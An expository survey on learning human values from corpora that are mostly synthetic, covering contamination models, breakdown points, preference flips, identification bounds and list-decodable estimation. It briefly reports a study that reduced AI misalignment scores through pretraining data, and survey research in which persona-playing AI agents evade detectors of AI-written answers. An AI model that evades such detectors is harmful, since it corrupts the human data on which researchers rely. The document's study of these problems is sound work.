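# Learning human values from corpora where synthetic text is the overwhelming majority

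## What it means to learn values from text, and where synthetic text enters

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, usually on a large part of the public web. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns patterns in how people judge things, such as which acts they condemn or excuse and which of two answers to a question they prefer. Developers then refine these patterns with smaller datasets made for the purpose. Learning values can therefore be seen as a statistical task of inferring people's judgments from what they wrote or chose.

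Learning human values from text assumes that the data come from people, but a shrinking share of the data does. Language models now write web pages, the sample answers used to train newer models, and many of the judgments about which of two answers is better.

### The quantity to estimate

"Human values" is too vague to serve as an estimand, the quantity a study sets out to measure. The estimand here is a distribution of judgments about what is good, permitted or preferable, meaning the share of people in a given population who hold each possible judgment on a given question.

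Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses an example from a Pew Research Center survey. The survey asked what priority people would give to more federal spending on education, for the sake of future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent chose a lower priority, and 3.9 percent thought it should not happen at all. Jo writes this human distribution as P(y | x), the probability of answer y to question x, and the model's distribution as Q(y | x). The aim is to make the distance between them small. A model that always gave the most common answer, "a top priority", would do badly, because its total variation distance from the human distribution (half the sum of the absolute gaps between the shares) would be about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

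The formula doesn't specify whose answers count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that any claim about matching human views must name its reference population, because a national average and the average of one age group are different quantities even when both come from the same poll. In their hypothetical example, members of two equally large groups choose option A with probability 0.8 and 0.2, so the population as a whole chooses A half the time. A model that swapped the two groups' probabilities would match the overall average exactly but be off by 0.6 for each group.

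Wu and Bodhwani also separate the aim of matching frequencies from two others, covering the range of views people hold and answering faithfully from a stated perspective. Matching frequencies matters most for what follows because synthetic data distorts frequencies first.

Even when all the data comes from people, those people may not be the population whose values the model is meant to learn. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to supply the human data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. This is a sampling problem, and synthetic text adds a separate problem.

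### Three routes from people to models

Most of a model's training text comes in pretraining, the long initial phase of next-word prediction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for the five categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Models that had gone through pretraining alone already represented all five separately, and later training only strengthened or weakened this structure. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training text of OLMo-2-32B, which is open to inspection, for documents that matched the model's moral answers. For answers in English, 96.4 percent of the matching documents came from pretraining. That figure is suggestive at best, because a document can resemble an answer without having caused it, and because later phases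 accounted for a much larger share in Russian.

An experiment that changes the pretraining text provides better evidence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect weakened but survived later training. The experiment concerned the conduct of AI systems, not human opinion at large. Still, it shows that pretraining text shifts behaviour and, because the added documents were synthetic, that machine-written text can have this effect.

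Models can also learn values from demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers their contractors wrote. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with Tülu 3, a later open recipe that uses about a million examples, most of them synthetic.

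*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that demonstrations strongly influence a model's values. It defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it, and used 550 questions on 11 topics to track these probabilities through training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations set the stances early, and standard preference training afterwards rarely changed them. The stances depended heavily on the dataset. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. When the model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its neutrality hardly changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

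WildChat records real conversations, but people wrote only the questions and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, so this is not a comparison of human data with machine data. Fine-tuning commonly trains only on the replies, as Lambert explains, and Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality of models trained on WildChat to GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides.

The remaining route is pairwise preference. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

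P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same constant to both scores does not change it. A reward model is a language model with an added output that turns a prompt and an answer into one such score. Developers adjust its parameters to maximize the probability the formula gives to the judges' choices. They then train the main language model to produce answers that score well.

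Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to deep learning with simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the person had answered at random. Even this early model therefore allowed for a small amount of contamination, which was harmless because random answers pull every preference towards one half without favouring either side.

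The three routes are not independent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs on identical data. The gap narrowed as the data grew, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With models from a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, 100,000 were not enough. A reward model trained on a modest set of genuine human preferences therefore still carries values from its pretraining text, and cleaning up one route does not clean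 up the others.

### Synthetic text as contamination

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and finds such text on about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026. The term can also cover preference judgments that a model made in place of a person. Lambert reports that synthetic data have largely replaced human data for demonstrations, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference judgments as a competitive advantage.

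Let h be the human share, the fraction of the data that comes from people, so that the synthetic share is 1−h. The mixture model of contamination then describes what a learner observes:

P_observed = h × P_human + (1−h) × P_synthetic

Contamination here means any data from outside the population one wants to learn about. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write the statistician Peter Huber's contamination model as P = (1−ε)X + εN, where X is the distribution of interest, N is noise that an adversary may choose freely, and ε is what the notation above calls 1−h. Huber's adversary can only add bad data, without looking at the good. Diakonikolas and Kane mostly study a harsher version, in which the adversary inspects the sample and replaces part of it, and they assume that ε is below one half. A corpus with a synthetic majority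 violates that assumption. Its synthetic share also exceeds the breakdown point of the classical robust estimators, which is the largest fraction of bad data they tolerate before it can make their estimates arbitrarily wrong.

The formula assigns each item to a single source, although a person may draft a paragraph and a model may rewrite half of it. It also uses a single h for all questions, although machines may write far more about some questions than about others.

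A deeper objection is that machine text descends from human text, because language models learned to write from people. Machine-made preferences also derive from people. In Constitutional AI, a method of the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a list of principles that people wrote. Synthetic data of this kind carry real information about human values, unlike the arbitrary noise N.

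Whether to call machine text contamination is therefore a modelling choice that depends on the estimand. Machine-written pages are good data for estimating which opinions a reader meets online. If the aim is to estimate what people judge, a machine's verdict is useful only as far as it tracks theirs, and training on human text does not guarantee that it does. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic data are "low-noise and high-bias". A larger sample averages out noise but not bias, so a million machine verdicts yield a very precise estimate of the machine's preferences rather than people's. The number of steps between human judgments and machine text also grows over time because, as Visokay and colleagues point out, earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones through the web.

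The mixture model is the cautious starting point. It does not count synthetic data as evidence of human values just because the models that generated them learned from human text. Anyone who thinks this origin makes the data informative can add that as an explicit assumption and see how much it helps.

### An indifference that nobody has

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Let A and B be two answers to the same question about how to act. People prefer A to B with probability 0.9. Machine authors prefer A with probability 0.4, which is to say that they lean mildly towards B. The human share h is 0.2. In the pooled data, A then wins with probability

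0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5

The pooled data show no preference between A and B, although people prefer A and machines prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, which is about 2.2 in favour of A for people and about 0.4 in favour of B for machines. A reward model that fits the pooled data well gives A and B the same score. Collecting more comparisons from the same mixture only makes the estimated probability of choosing A, 0.5, more certain.

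With these preferences, the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.4 + 0.5h, so the majority is for A when h is above 0.2 and for B when h is below it, with a tie at 0.2. At h = 0.1, 55 percent of the pooled preferences are for B, though nine people in ten still prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general form of the problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. In their opening example, the hidden context is income. An assistant for college applicants learns to play down a grant for poor students because most of the users who rate it are well off. They proved that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others in the pooled data. Authorship is also hidden context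 if the data do not record who or what made each choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many evaluators produces a score that depends in part on how the sample came about (in the example, this dependence is h), rather than a neutral "human preference".

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This can reveal that the judges disagree, but it would not identify which judges are human.

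Someone who knew both h and the machines' preference could recover the human preference from the mixture: (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.9. In practice both are uncertain, and often so is the authorship of a given item. Three kinds of evidence help show what can still be learned about human values when h is well below one half. Theorems establish what a learner can and cannot recover from a mixture under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments, in which researchers corrupt preferences or training text by a known amount, test how actual models respond. Measurements of the web, and of the filters that developers apply to it, indicate which of those conditions real corpora come close to.

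## Theory: why a synthetic majority defeats single answers, and what can still be bounded

The classical guarantees of robust statistics hold only when less than half the data is corrupted. The argument for this limit is short, and it also gives an idea of what a learner can still find out from a mostly synthetic corpus.

### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simpler form for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it for a sample of n values, k of which an adversary replaces with any numbers. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far. Some authors use the largest harmless k instead, which changes the result by only 1/n.

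Suppose five people say how many days' notice a landlord should give before ending a tenancy, and they answer 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The mean and the median are both 30. If someone changes the 40 to 1,000,000, the mean jumps to 200,022 and the median stays at 30. One bad answer can move the mean arbitrarily far in a sample of any size n, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

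The median, the middle value in sorted order, stays at 30. Two bad answers can move it, but only within the range of the genuine ones, from 20 to 40. Three bad answers out of five can move it to any value. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the smallest fraction of bad answers that can do this in a sample of n as (n+1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. For large samples this is about one half.

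### Why no single answer survives a synthetic majority

No reasonable estimate of a typical value withstands more corruption than the median. If every answer rises by ten days, the estimate should rise by ten days too. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows why any estimate that meets this requirement can fail once half the values are corrupted. Suppose there is an even number of genuine values. Sample 1 adds a large number c to the first half of them and leaves the second half unchanged. Sample 2 leaves the first half unchanged and subtracts c from the second half. Every value in sample 1 is then exactly c larger than its counterpart in sample 2, so the two estimates differ by c. At least one of them must therefore lie c/2 or more from the estimate on the genuine data, and an adversary can make c as large as they like.

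A more general argument applies to any estimator. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which h is exactly one half and the fake data have the same distribution as the real data, except for a shifted mean. The learner sees two clusters of the same size and shape. People could have produced either one, and the data would be identical in both cases. Any procedure that returns one answer therefore returns the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them it is wrong by at least half the distance between the clusters. A larger sample defines the clusters more precisely but doesn't show which one people produced.

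The ambiguity grows as the human share shrinks. If h is 1/k, the synthetic data can form k−1 other clusters, each as large and as plausible as the human one. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that even a learner who knew the sample's distribution exactly could not tell which cluster was the right one. At h = 0.2 there can be five clusters, with typical answers of, for example, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. The best single guess is then 30, which is wrong by 20 days if the human cluster is at either end, and the clusters could be even further apart. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) concludes that asking for one solution is ill-posed when h is at most one half. A learner can instead return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The next section covers this approach, called list-decodable learning.

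All of this concerns the worst case, which arises only when the contamination closely imitates the real data. Davies and Gather illustrate this with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, then the same three with λ added. Every estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data breaks down on this sample as λ grows. If the fourth number is 1.51+λ instead of 1.5+λ, the two halves no longer match, and it is easy to construct an estimator that does not break down. They add that a signal lying close to a straight line may be recoverable even when 99 percent of the data is noise.

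The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a single correct answer regardless of what the machines wrote. It does not rule out learning from some corpora with a synthetic majority. With noise from a faulty sensor, the worst case would be unlikely. But language models learn to produce text that resembles human text, so a learner cannot assume that their opinions will form a cluster with a visibly different shape.

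### Quantities that cannot run off to infinity

The breakdown point suits quantities without an upper limit, such as a number of days. The share of people who hold a judgment lies between 0 and 1, and no adversary can push an estimate of it outside that range, so the definition, taken literally, is almost useless here. Davies and Gather cite a result of Ruckstuhl and Welsh that estimators of a simple proportion can have a breakdown point of 1, and they note that any known range for the answer has the same effect. A constant estimator, which Oja calls "stupid", never breaks down either, since it reports 50 percent whatever the data.

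He (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows that the wording of the definition of breakdown is easy to exploit. Any estimator can be modified to report the sample size n when its result exceeds n, and −n when its result falls below −n. The result can then never be infinite, so the estimator never breaks down, although it is no more trustworthy than before. He recommends keeping to the spirit of the definition, which he takes to be the smallest fraction of contamination that could make an estimate totally uninformative.

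By that standard, a synthetic majority damages a share only partially. Let h be 0.2 and let 90 percent of people endorse A. If no machine text endorses A, the observed share is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all of it does, the observed share is 0.98. If only 10 percent of people endorse A, the observed share lies between 0.02 and 0.82. An observed share of 0.5 is possible in both cases, so it doesn't help decide between them, but a share of 0.95 is possible only in the first.

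Oja makes a similar proposal for estimators in general. He considers the whole set of values that an estimate could take with a given number of outliers, rather than just whether outliers could send it to infinity. In his view, the estimate breaks down when that set no longer depends on the genuine data. In the example, the set runs from 0.18 to 0.98 or from 0.02 to 0.82 depending on what people think, so the observed share still carries information about their views.

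### Flipped preferences

For pairwise preferences the limit of one half comes back in another form. Let p be the probability that a person prefers A to B, and suppose that each recorded choice is reversed with probability r, the flip rate. The probability of seeing A chosen is then

q = (1−r)p + r(1−p)

which rearranges to

q − 1/2 = (1−2r)(p − 1/2)

A flip rate of r multiplies the preference's distance from an even split by 1−2r. If p is 0.9, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the observed preference to 0.74, and a flip rate of 0.4 lowers it to 0.58. At r = 0.5, the observed preference is one half for every value of p, so the data carry no information about p. Above r = 0.5, the observed order reverses. At r = 0.8, A wins 26 percent of the recorded comparisons, although nine people in ten prefer it.

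A learner who knows the flip rate r can recover the true preference p from the observed rate q, using p = (q−r)/(1−2r), whether r is above or below one half. With q = 0.26 and r = 0.8, this gives p = 0.9. A learner who doesn't know r can't distinguish this case from one where p = 0.1 and r = 0.2, which also gives q = 0.26. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates a flip rate along with a reward model, therefore treats the rate as identifiable only below one half. It tested the estimator with at most 20 percent of the labels reversed, well below that limit.

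The flip rate r depends on both the human share h and what the machines prefer. If machines hold exactly the opposite preferences to people, r equals the synthetic share, 1−h. If they choose at random, half of their choices match people's by chance, so r is (1−h)/2, which stays below one half as long as the data includes any human choices. If they share people's preferences, r is zero. At h = 0.2, r could therefore be 0.8, 0.4 or 0. In the introductory example, where machines chose A with probability 0.4, the equivalent flip rate was exactly one half. The equivalent rate will usually differ between pairs of answers, because machines agree with people about some things and not others, so a single r for the whole dataset is a simplification.

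*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops that simplification and estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. Its loss function, one of several that correct for flips, follows the algebra closely. A comparison with an estimated flip probability of one half gets no weight, and one with a higher probability can push the model towards the answer that the recorded judge rejected.

Could a learner find the flipped labels and discard them? *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) works out how well anyone could do this from a single label per comparison, even with the true scores in hand. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the smallest achievable error rate is

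1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where d is the difference between the true scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is simply the probability of the less popular choice. When people prefer A nine times in ten, the best detector of flips is wrong 10 percent of the time. When they prefer it six times in ten, the detector is wrong 40 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The paper also proves that if a fixed fraction of the comparisons have score differences below some limit, the chance of identifying every flipped label correctly goes to zero as the dataset grows. The labels that are hardest to check are thus those on which people themselves disagree.

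Modeling the judges as several types does not pick out the human type either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify how preferences are distributed across types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Even then, separating the types would not by itself reveal which one was human.

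### What ranking theory assumes about the majority

*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) studies the same problem with many items instead of two, where the goal is to find the K best of n items from pairwise comparisons. Faithful judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and adversarial judges reverse its probabilities, so if faithful judges prefer A to B with probability 0.9, adversarial judges do so with probability 0.1. If h is the share of faithful judges, this is the flip model with r = 1−h.

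Suh and colleagues assume that h is above one half. They note that at one half, every comparison is a fair coin toss. They regard the case below one half as a mirror image, since the analyst can swap all the answers and proceed as before. This is correct only if the analyst knows which side of one half the data are on.

When h is known, their method corrects each observed frequency with the inversion formula above and then ranks the items. It needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(2h−1)², and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At h = 0.6 it needs 25 times as many comparisons as it would with an entirely faithful population, and at h = 0.51 it needs 2,500 times as many. At h = 0.2, however, it needs only about 2.8 times as many, because a large majority that always takes the opposite side is nearly as informative as a faithful one if the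 analyst knows about it.

If h is unknown but above one half, Suh and colleagues estimate it first. Their guarantee then requires a number of comparisons that grows with the fourth power of 1/(2h−1) instead of the square, and they leave open whether this increase is avoidable. They also consider judges who answer at random. Random answers dilute the human signal, but more data can make up for this even when h is one half or less. The number of comparisons required grows as 1/h², so at h = 0.2 it is 25 times the number required with faithful judges alone.

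A language model is unlikely to satisfy the exact mirror image assumption. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) drop it in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*. Their bad voters, called Byzantine, know the true scores, the good voters' answers and the ranking algorithm, and they can coordinate. Datar and colleagues prove that Rank Centrality, a standard method that scores items using a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, can fail when any constant fraction of voters is Byzantine. In simulations with 200 items, about 30 percent of voters voting against the true order were enough to make its ranking essentially random.

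Datar and colleagues' own algorithm asks each voter for many comparisons and removes groups of voters whose answers deviate too far from the rest. It has an asymptotic guarantee for any Byzantine share strictly below one half. With the settings used in the proof, the filter would differ from plain Rank Centrality only at more than 10²¹ items, so they loosened the settings for their experiments. The loosened version beat Rank Centrality against most of the strategies they tried. The algorithm also requires a record of which voter gave which answers. Most real datasets lack this information, so they had to use complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people.

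They prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the scores when at least half the voters are Byzantine. The proof uses the two-worlds argument again. In one world, good voters follow one set of scores and Byzantine voters follow another. In the other world, the roles are swapped. If the two groups are the same size, the votes look the same in both worlds. An algorithm that succeeded more than half the time in both worlds would have to return some ranking close to both sets of scores, which is impossible if they are far apart.

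Ranking theory thus handles a synthetic majority only with a further assumption, such as that the majority is random or exactly contrary. The alternative is to use outside information. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a few ratings by a trusted person can be enough even when only a small fraction of raters is reliable.

### Bounding the answer instead of estimating it

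The econometricians Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski observed in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992) that the usual assumptions of robust statistics do not determine the quantity of interest, even with unlimited data. They therefore saw little reason to look for a good single estimate, and proposed reporting the full range of values compatible with the data and the assumptions instead. This range is now known as the identification bounds. The published version of the paper is *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).

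*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the underlying problem to the sociologists Duncan and Davis, who showed with a numerical example in 1953 that a mixture does not generally determine its components. Horowitz and Manski later gave a formal account of what can be learned about the components from the mixture.

They require one piece of outside knowledge, an upper limit L on the probability that an observation is erroneous. Here, L is the largest synthetic share the analyst considers possible. They distinguish two models of how errors arise. In the **contaminated sampling** model, errors occur independently of the true values they replace, so the remaining human answers are a fair sample of what people think. In the **corrupted sampling** model, errors may replace some true values more often than others, as would happen in a survey if people with one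 opinion were more likely to let a chatbot answer for them. "Contaminated" has a narrower meaning here than in the introduction.

Under contaminated sampling, let Q be the observed share that endorses A. If the synthetic share is L and none of the synthetic data endorses A, all the endorsements come from people, who make up 1−L of the data, and the human share endorsing A is Q/(1−L). If all the synthetic data endorses A, only Q−L is left for people, and the human share is (Q−L)/(1−L). The truth lies between these two values:

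(Q−L)/(1−L) ≤ human share endorsing A ≤ Q/(1−L)

A limit below 0 is set to 0, and a limit above 1 is set to 1. A synthetic share smaller than L gives a narrower range inside this one. Without further assumptions nobody can tighten the bounds, because every value between them is compatible with the data.

With L = 0.8, an observed share of 0.5 gives limits of −1.5 and 2.5, which don't rule out any share of people from 0 to 1. An observed share of 0.95 gives a lower limit of 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, so at least three quarters of people endorse A, even though as much as four fifths of the data may be synthetic and the analyst doesn't know what share of the synthetic text favors A.

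| Observed share endorsing A | Human share if L = 0.2 | Human share if L = 0.5 | Human share if L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.938 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

Under corrupted sampling, the bounds are Q−L and Q+L, again cut to the range from 0 to 1. The same observation of 0.95 now implies only that at least 15 percent of people endorse A. The difference between 75 and 15 percent comes entirely from the assumption that the remaining human answers are representative, which cannot be tested from the observed shares alone.

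Even a perfect detector of synthetic answers would not remove this problem. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies the approach to medical-style trials with yes-or-no outcomes, in which the analyst can see which outcomes are unusable. The bounds on the difference between two treatments are still as wide as the sum of the two contamination rates. If 80 percent of outcomes in each arm are unusable, the width is 1.6 out of a possible 2. Discarding the unusable outcomes does not show what the missing answers would have been, unless the analyst can assume that they resemble the rest.

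Horowitz and Manski illustrated both models with American household incomes for 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in computed values for households that did not answer fully, a modest early case of machine-made answers replacing people's. They put the share of such households at no more than 12.1 percent. In the combined data, 51.5 percent of households had incomes below $30,000. The bounds on that figure were 44.8 and 58.6 percent for households that had answered fully. For all households, they were 39.4 and 63.6 percent, a 24-point range even though at most about one eighth of households had computed values.

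### Medians, and a conflict that is only apparent

For numerical quantities, Horowitz and Manski bound the median and other quantiles. With L = 0.8 under contaminated sampling, the human median lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the observed data. This is because people supply at least a fifth of the values, so the lower and upper halves of the human values each make up at least a tenth of the data. The human median is at the 10th percentile if all the synthetic values lie above the human ones, and at the 90th if they all lie below. In the tenancy example, if the 10th percentile of all answers is 14 days and the 90th is 60, the median human answer is between 14 and 60 days.

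These bounds remain informative for every L below 1. This is consistent with the breakdown point of one half because the two results concern different problems. The breakdown point describes how far bad data that nobody has seen yet could pull the estimate, with the human distribution held fixed. Horowitz and Manski hold the *observed* distribution fixed and work out which human distributions could lie behind it. Once the data are in, the analyst can see that they contain no answers of a million days, and so can rule out many of the large errors that were possible beforehand.

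The assumption of contaminated sampling matters here too. Under corrupted sampling, the bounds on the median run from the observed quantile at 0.5−L to the one at 0.5+L. Neither quantile exists once L passes one half, so at L = 0.8 the median could be anything. This agrees with the classical breakdown point, which also allows the adversary to choose which values to replace. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates the two models and uses a known range for the true values in the corrupted case. Such a range exists for a share, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a number of days has no fixed upper limit.

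### Why near-unanimous values survive

Synthetic data can account for at most a share L of the endorsements in a dataset, so any observed agreement beyond L must come from people. At L = 0.8, an observed share above 0.8 sets a lower bound on the human share, and one below 0.2 sets an upper bound. An observed share between 0.2 and 0.8 is compatible with any human share from 0 to 1. The lower bound assumes that all the synthetic data endorses the same answer, which is plausible for a question on which all models agree. If every model endorses A, the observed share is 0.8 plus a fifth of the human share, and the lower bound equals the human share.

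Suppose the percentages in the introduction's Pew question on education spending had come from a dataset that was up to 80 percent synthetic, with the human part still representative. The least popular answer, at 3.9 percent, would imply that at most 19.5 percent of people opposed the spending altogether. Taken separately, the two most common answers, at 53.8 and 34.0 percent, would not limit how many people held each view. But combining answers can give a useful bound even when the separate answers don't. These two make up 87.8 percent, which implies that at least 39 percent of people considered the spending important or a top priority.

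Horowitz and Manski define the identification breakdown point as the error rate at which the bounds first reach an end of the possible range. For an observed share Q, it is the smaller of Q and 1−Q. At Q = 0.95, the upper bound reaches 1 when the error rate L is only 0.05, but the lower bound does not reach 0 until L is 0.95. The lower bound matters more for judgments that nearly everyone seems to hold, so the breakdown point overstates the problem for them.

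It is often more useful to start from a conclusion and ask how much contamination it can withstand. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) develops this approach for several assumptions at once. Under contaminated sampling, the conclusion that most people endorse A holds as long as the synthetic share L is below 2Q−1, where Q is the observed share endorsing A. If Q is 0.95, the conclusion holds up to a synthetic share of 90 percent. If Q is 0.7, the limit is 40 percent, and if Q is 0.55, it is only 10 percent. Under corrupted sampling the limit is Q−0.5, which is 45 percent when Q is 0.95.

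*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) proves a similar rule, starting from the honest votes. A threshold decision is safe if the fraction of votes an adversary can alter is smaller than the margin between the honest vote share and the threshold. No guarantee is possible once the fraction reaches that margin. With a threshold of one half, a nine-to-one majority has a margin of 0.4 and a 55 percent majority has a margin of 0.05, so an adversary can overturn the 55 percent majority by altering far fewer votes.

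This result helps with learning human values mainly where people nearly all agree. If almost all the judgments of an act in a mostly synthetic corpus condemn it, the corpus can still establish that people overwhelmingly condemn it. On questions such as immigration or public spending, the corpus alone cannot establish how people divide, and it may not even show which side has the majority. A distribution of judgments differs most from a single verdict on these questions, and matching human frequencies is most demanding there.

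### If nobody knows the limit

Every figure above depends on L. Horowitz and Manski point out that without it, the data place no restriction on the human distribution, since the whole sample might consist of errors. L also has to come from outside the sample. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) notes that a learner cannot estimate the share of good data from the sample alone, because a cluster of outliers can have the same form as the good data and almost any size.

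Detectors of synthetic text do worst on the most human-like answers, which makes them unreliable for measuring the synthetic share. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared genuine answers to three real surveys with answers generated by several language models. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but their performance fell towards chance when an agent took on the persona of a whole respondent. A method that combined behavioural cues raised the average score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though targeted prompting could get around individual cues. An estimate of L that relies on a detector may therefore be too low, which would make the resulting bounds too narrow.

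An error in L matters most when L is high, so an analyst needs a more precise estimate of L when human data is scarce. For an observed share of 0.95, raising L from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the floor under the human share only from 93.8 to 92.9 percent. Raising L from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the floor from 75 to 50 percent, and at L = 0.95 it falls to zero.

Horowitz and Manski consider but reject a possible argument for point estimates, that reporting one avoids having to name L. Without some limit on the error rate, nobody can tell how large the estimate's bias is or, for an unbounded quantity, whether the bias is even finite.

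## Theory: short lists of candidate values and small trusted samples

The bounds in the previous section treat each question separately. When a dataset records many judgments from the same person, a learner can also use the correlations between them. It can then often narrow what people might think to a few candidates, even when far less than half of the data comes from people. A trusted sample, a small set of data known to come from people, can then be used to identify the right candidate.

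### A list instead of a single answer

Balcan and colleagues introduced the idea of list-decodable learning in 2008. Charikar and colleagues call a learning problem (m, ε) list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. Their algorithm requires no assumptions about the synthetic data, but it needs a lower bound on h. A bound that is too low only makes the list longer and less accurate.

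This could be applied to values with a survey of 100 yes-or-no questions, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each respondent is then a point with 100 coordinates. The quantity to estimate is the average of the human points, which gives the share of people who say yes to each question.

Synthetic respondents that answer much as people do blend in with the human points and hardly move this average. Those that answer very differently could move it a long way, but they form a separate cluster. The learner reports that cluster's average as one more candidate, so it doesn't have to decide whether the cluster is human.

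The list stays short because each candidate needs enough data to support it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the argument for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. A candidate is plausible only if a human population centred on it could account for a share h of the observed points. If the plausible candidates in a set lie far apart and each point is assigned to the nearest one, at least half of the population around each candidate falls in that candidate's own region. Each region therefore holds at least h/2 of all the data. The regions don't overlap, so there are at most 2/h of them, or ten when h = 0.2. A sharper theorem by Charikar and colleagues lowers the limit to five for the same h. The earlier example of five equal clusters shows that the list can't be shorter in general.

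### How close the best candidate comes

Even the right candidate may be inaccurate, because the cluster it comes from may contain only part of the human data. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual methods cannot distinguish the whole human population from a subset that makes up a fraction h of it. If σ is the standard deviation of the human data, the subset's mean can differ from the full mean by up to σ√((1−h)/h), which is 2σ at h = 0.2 and about 10σ at h = 0.01.

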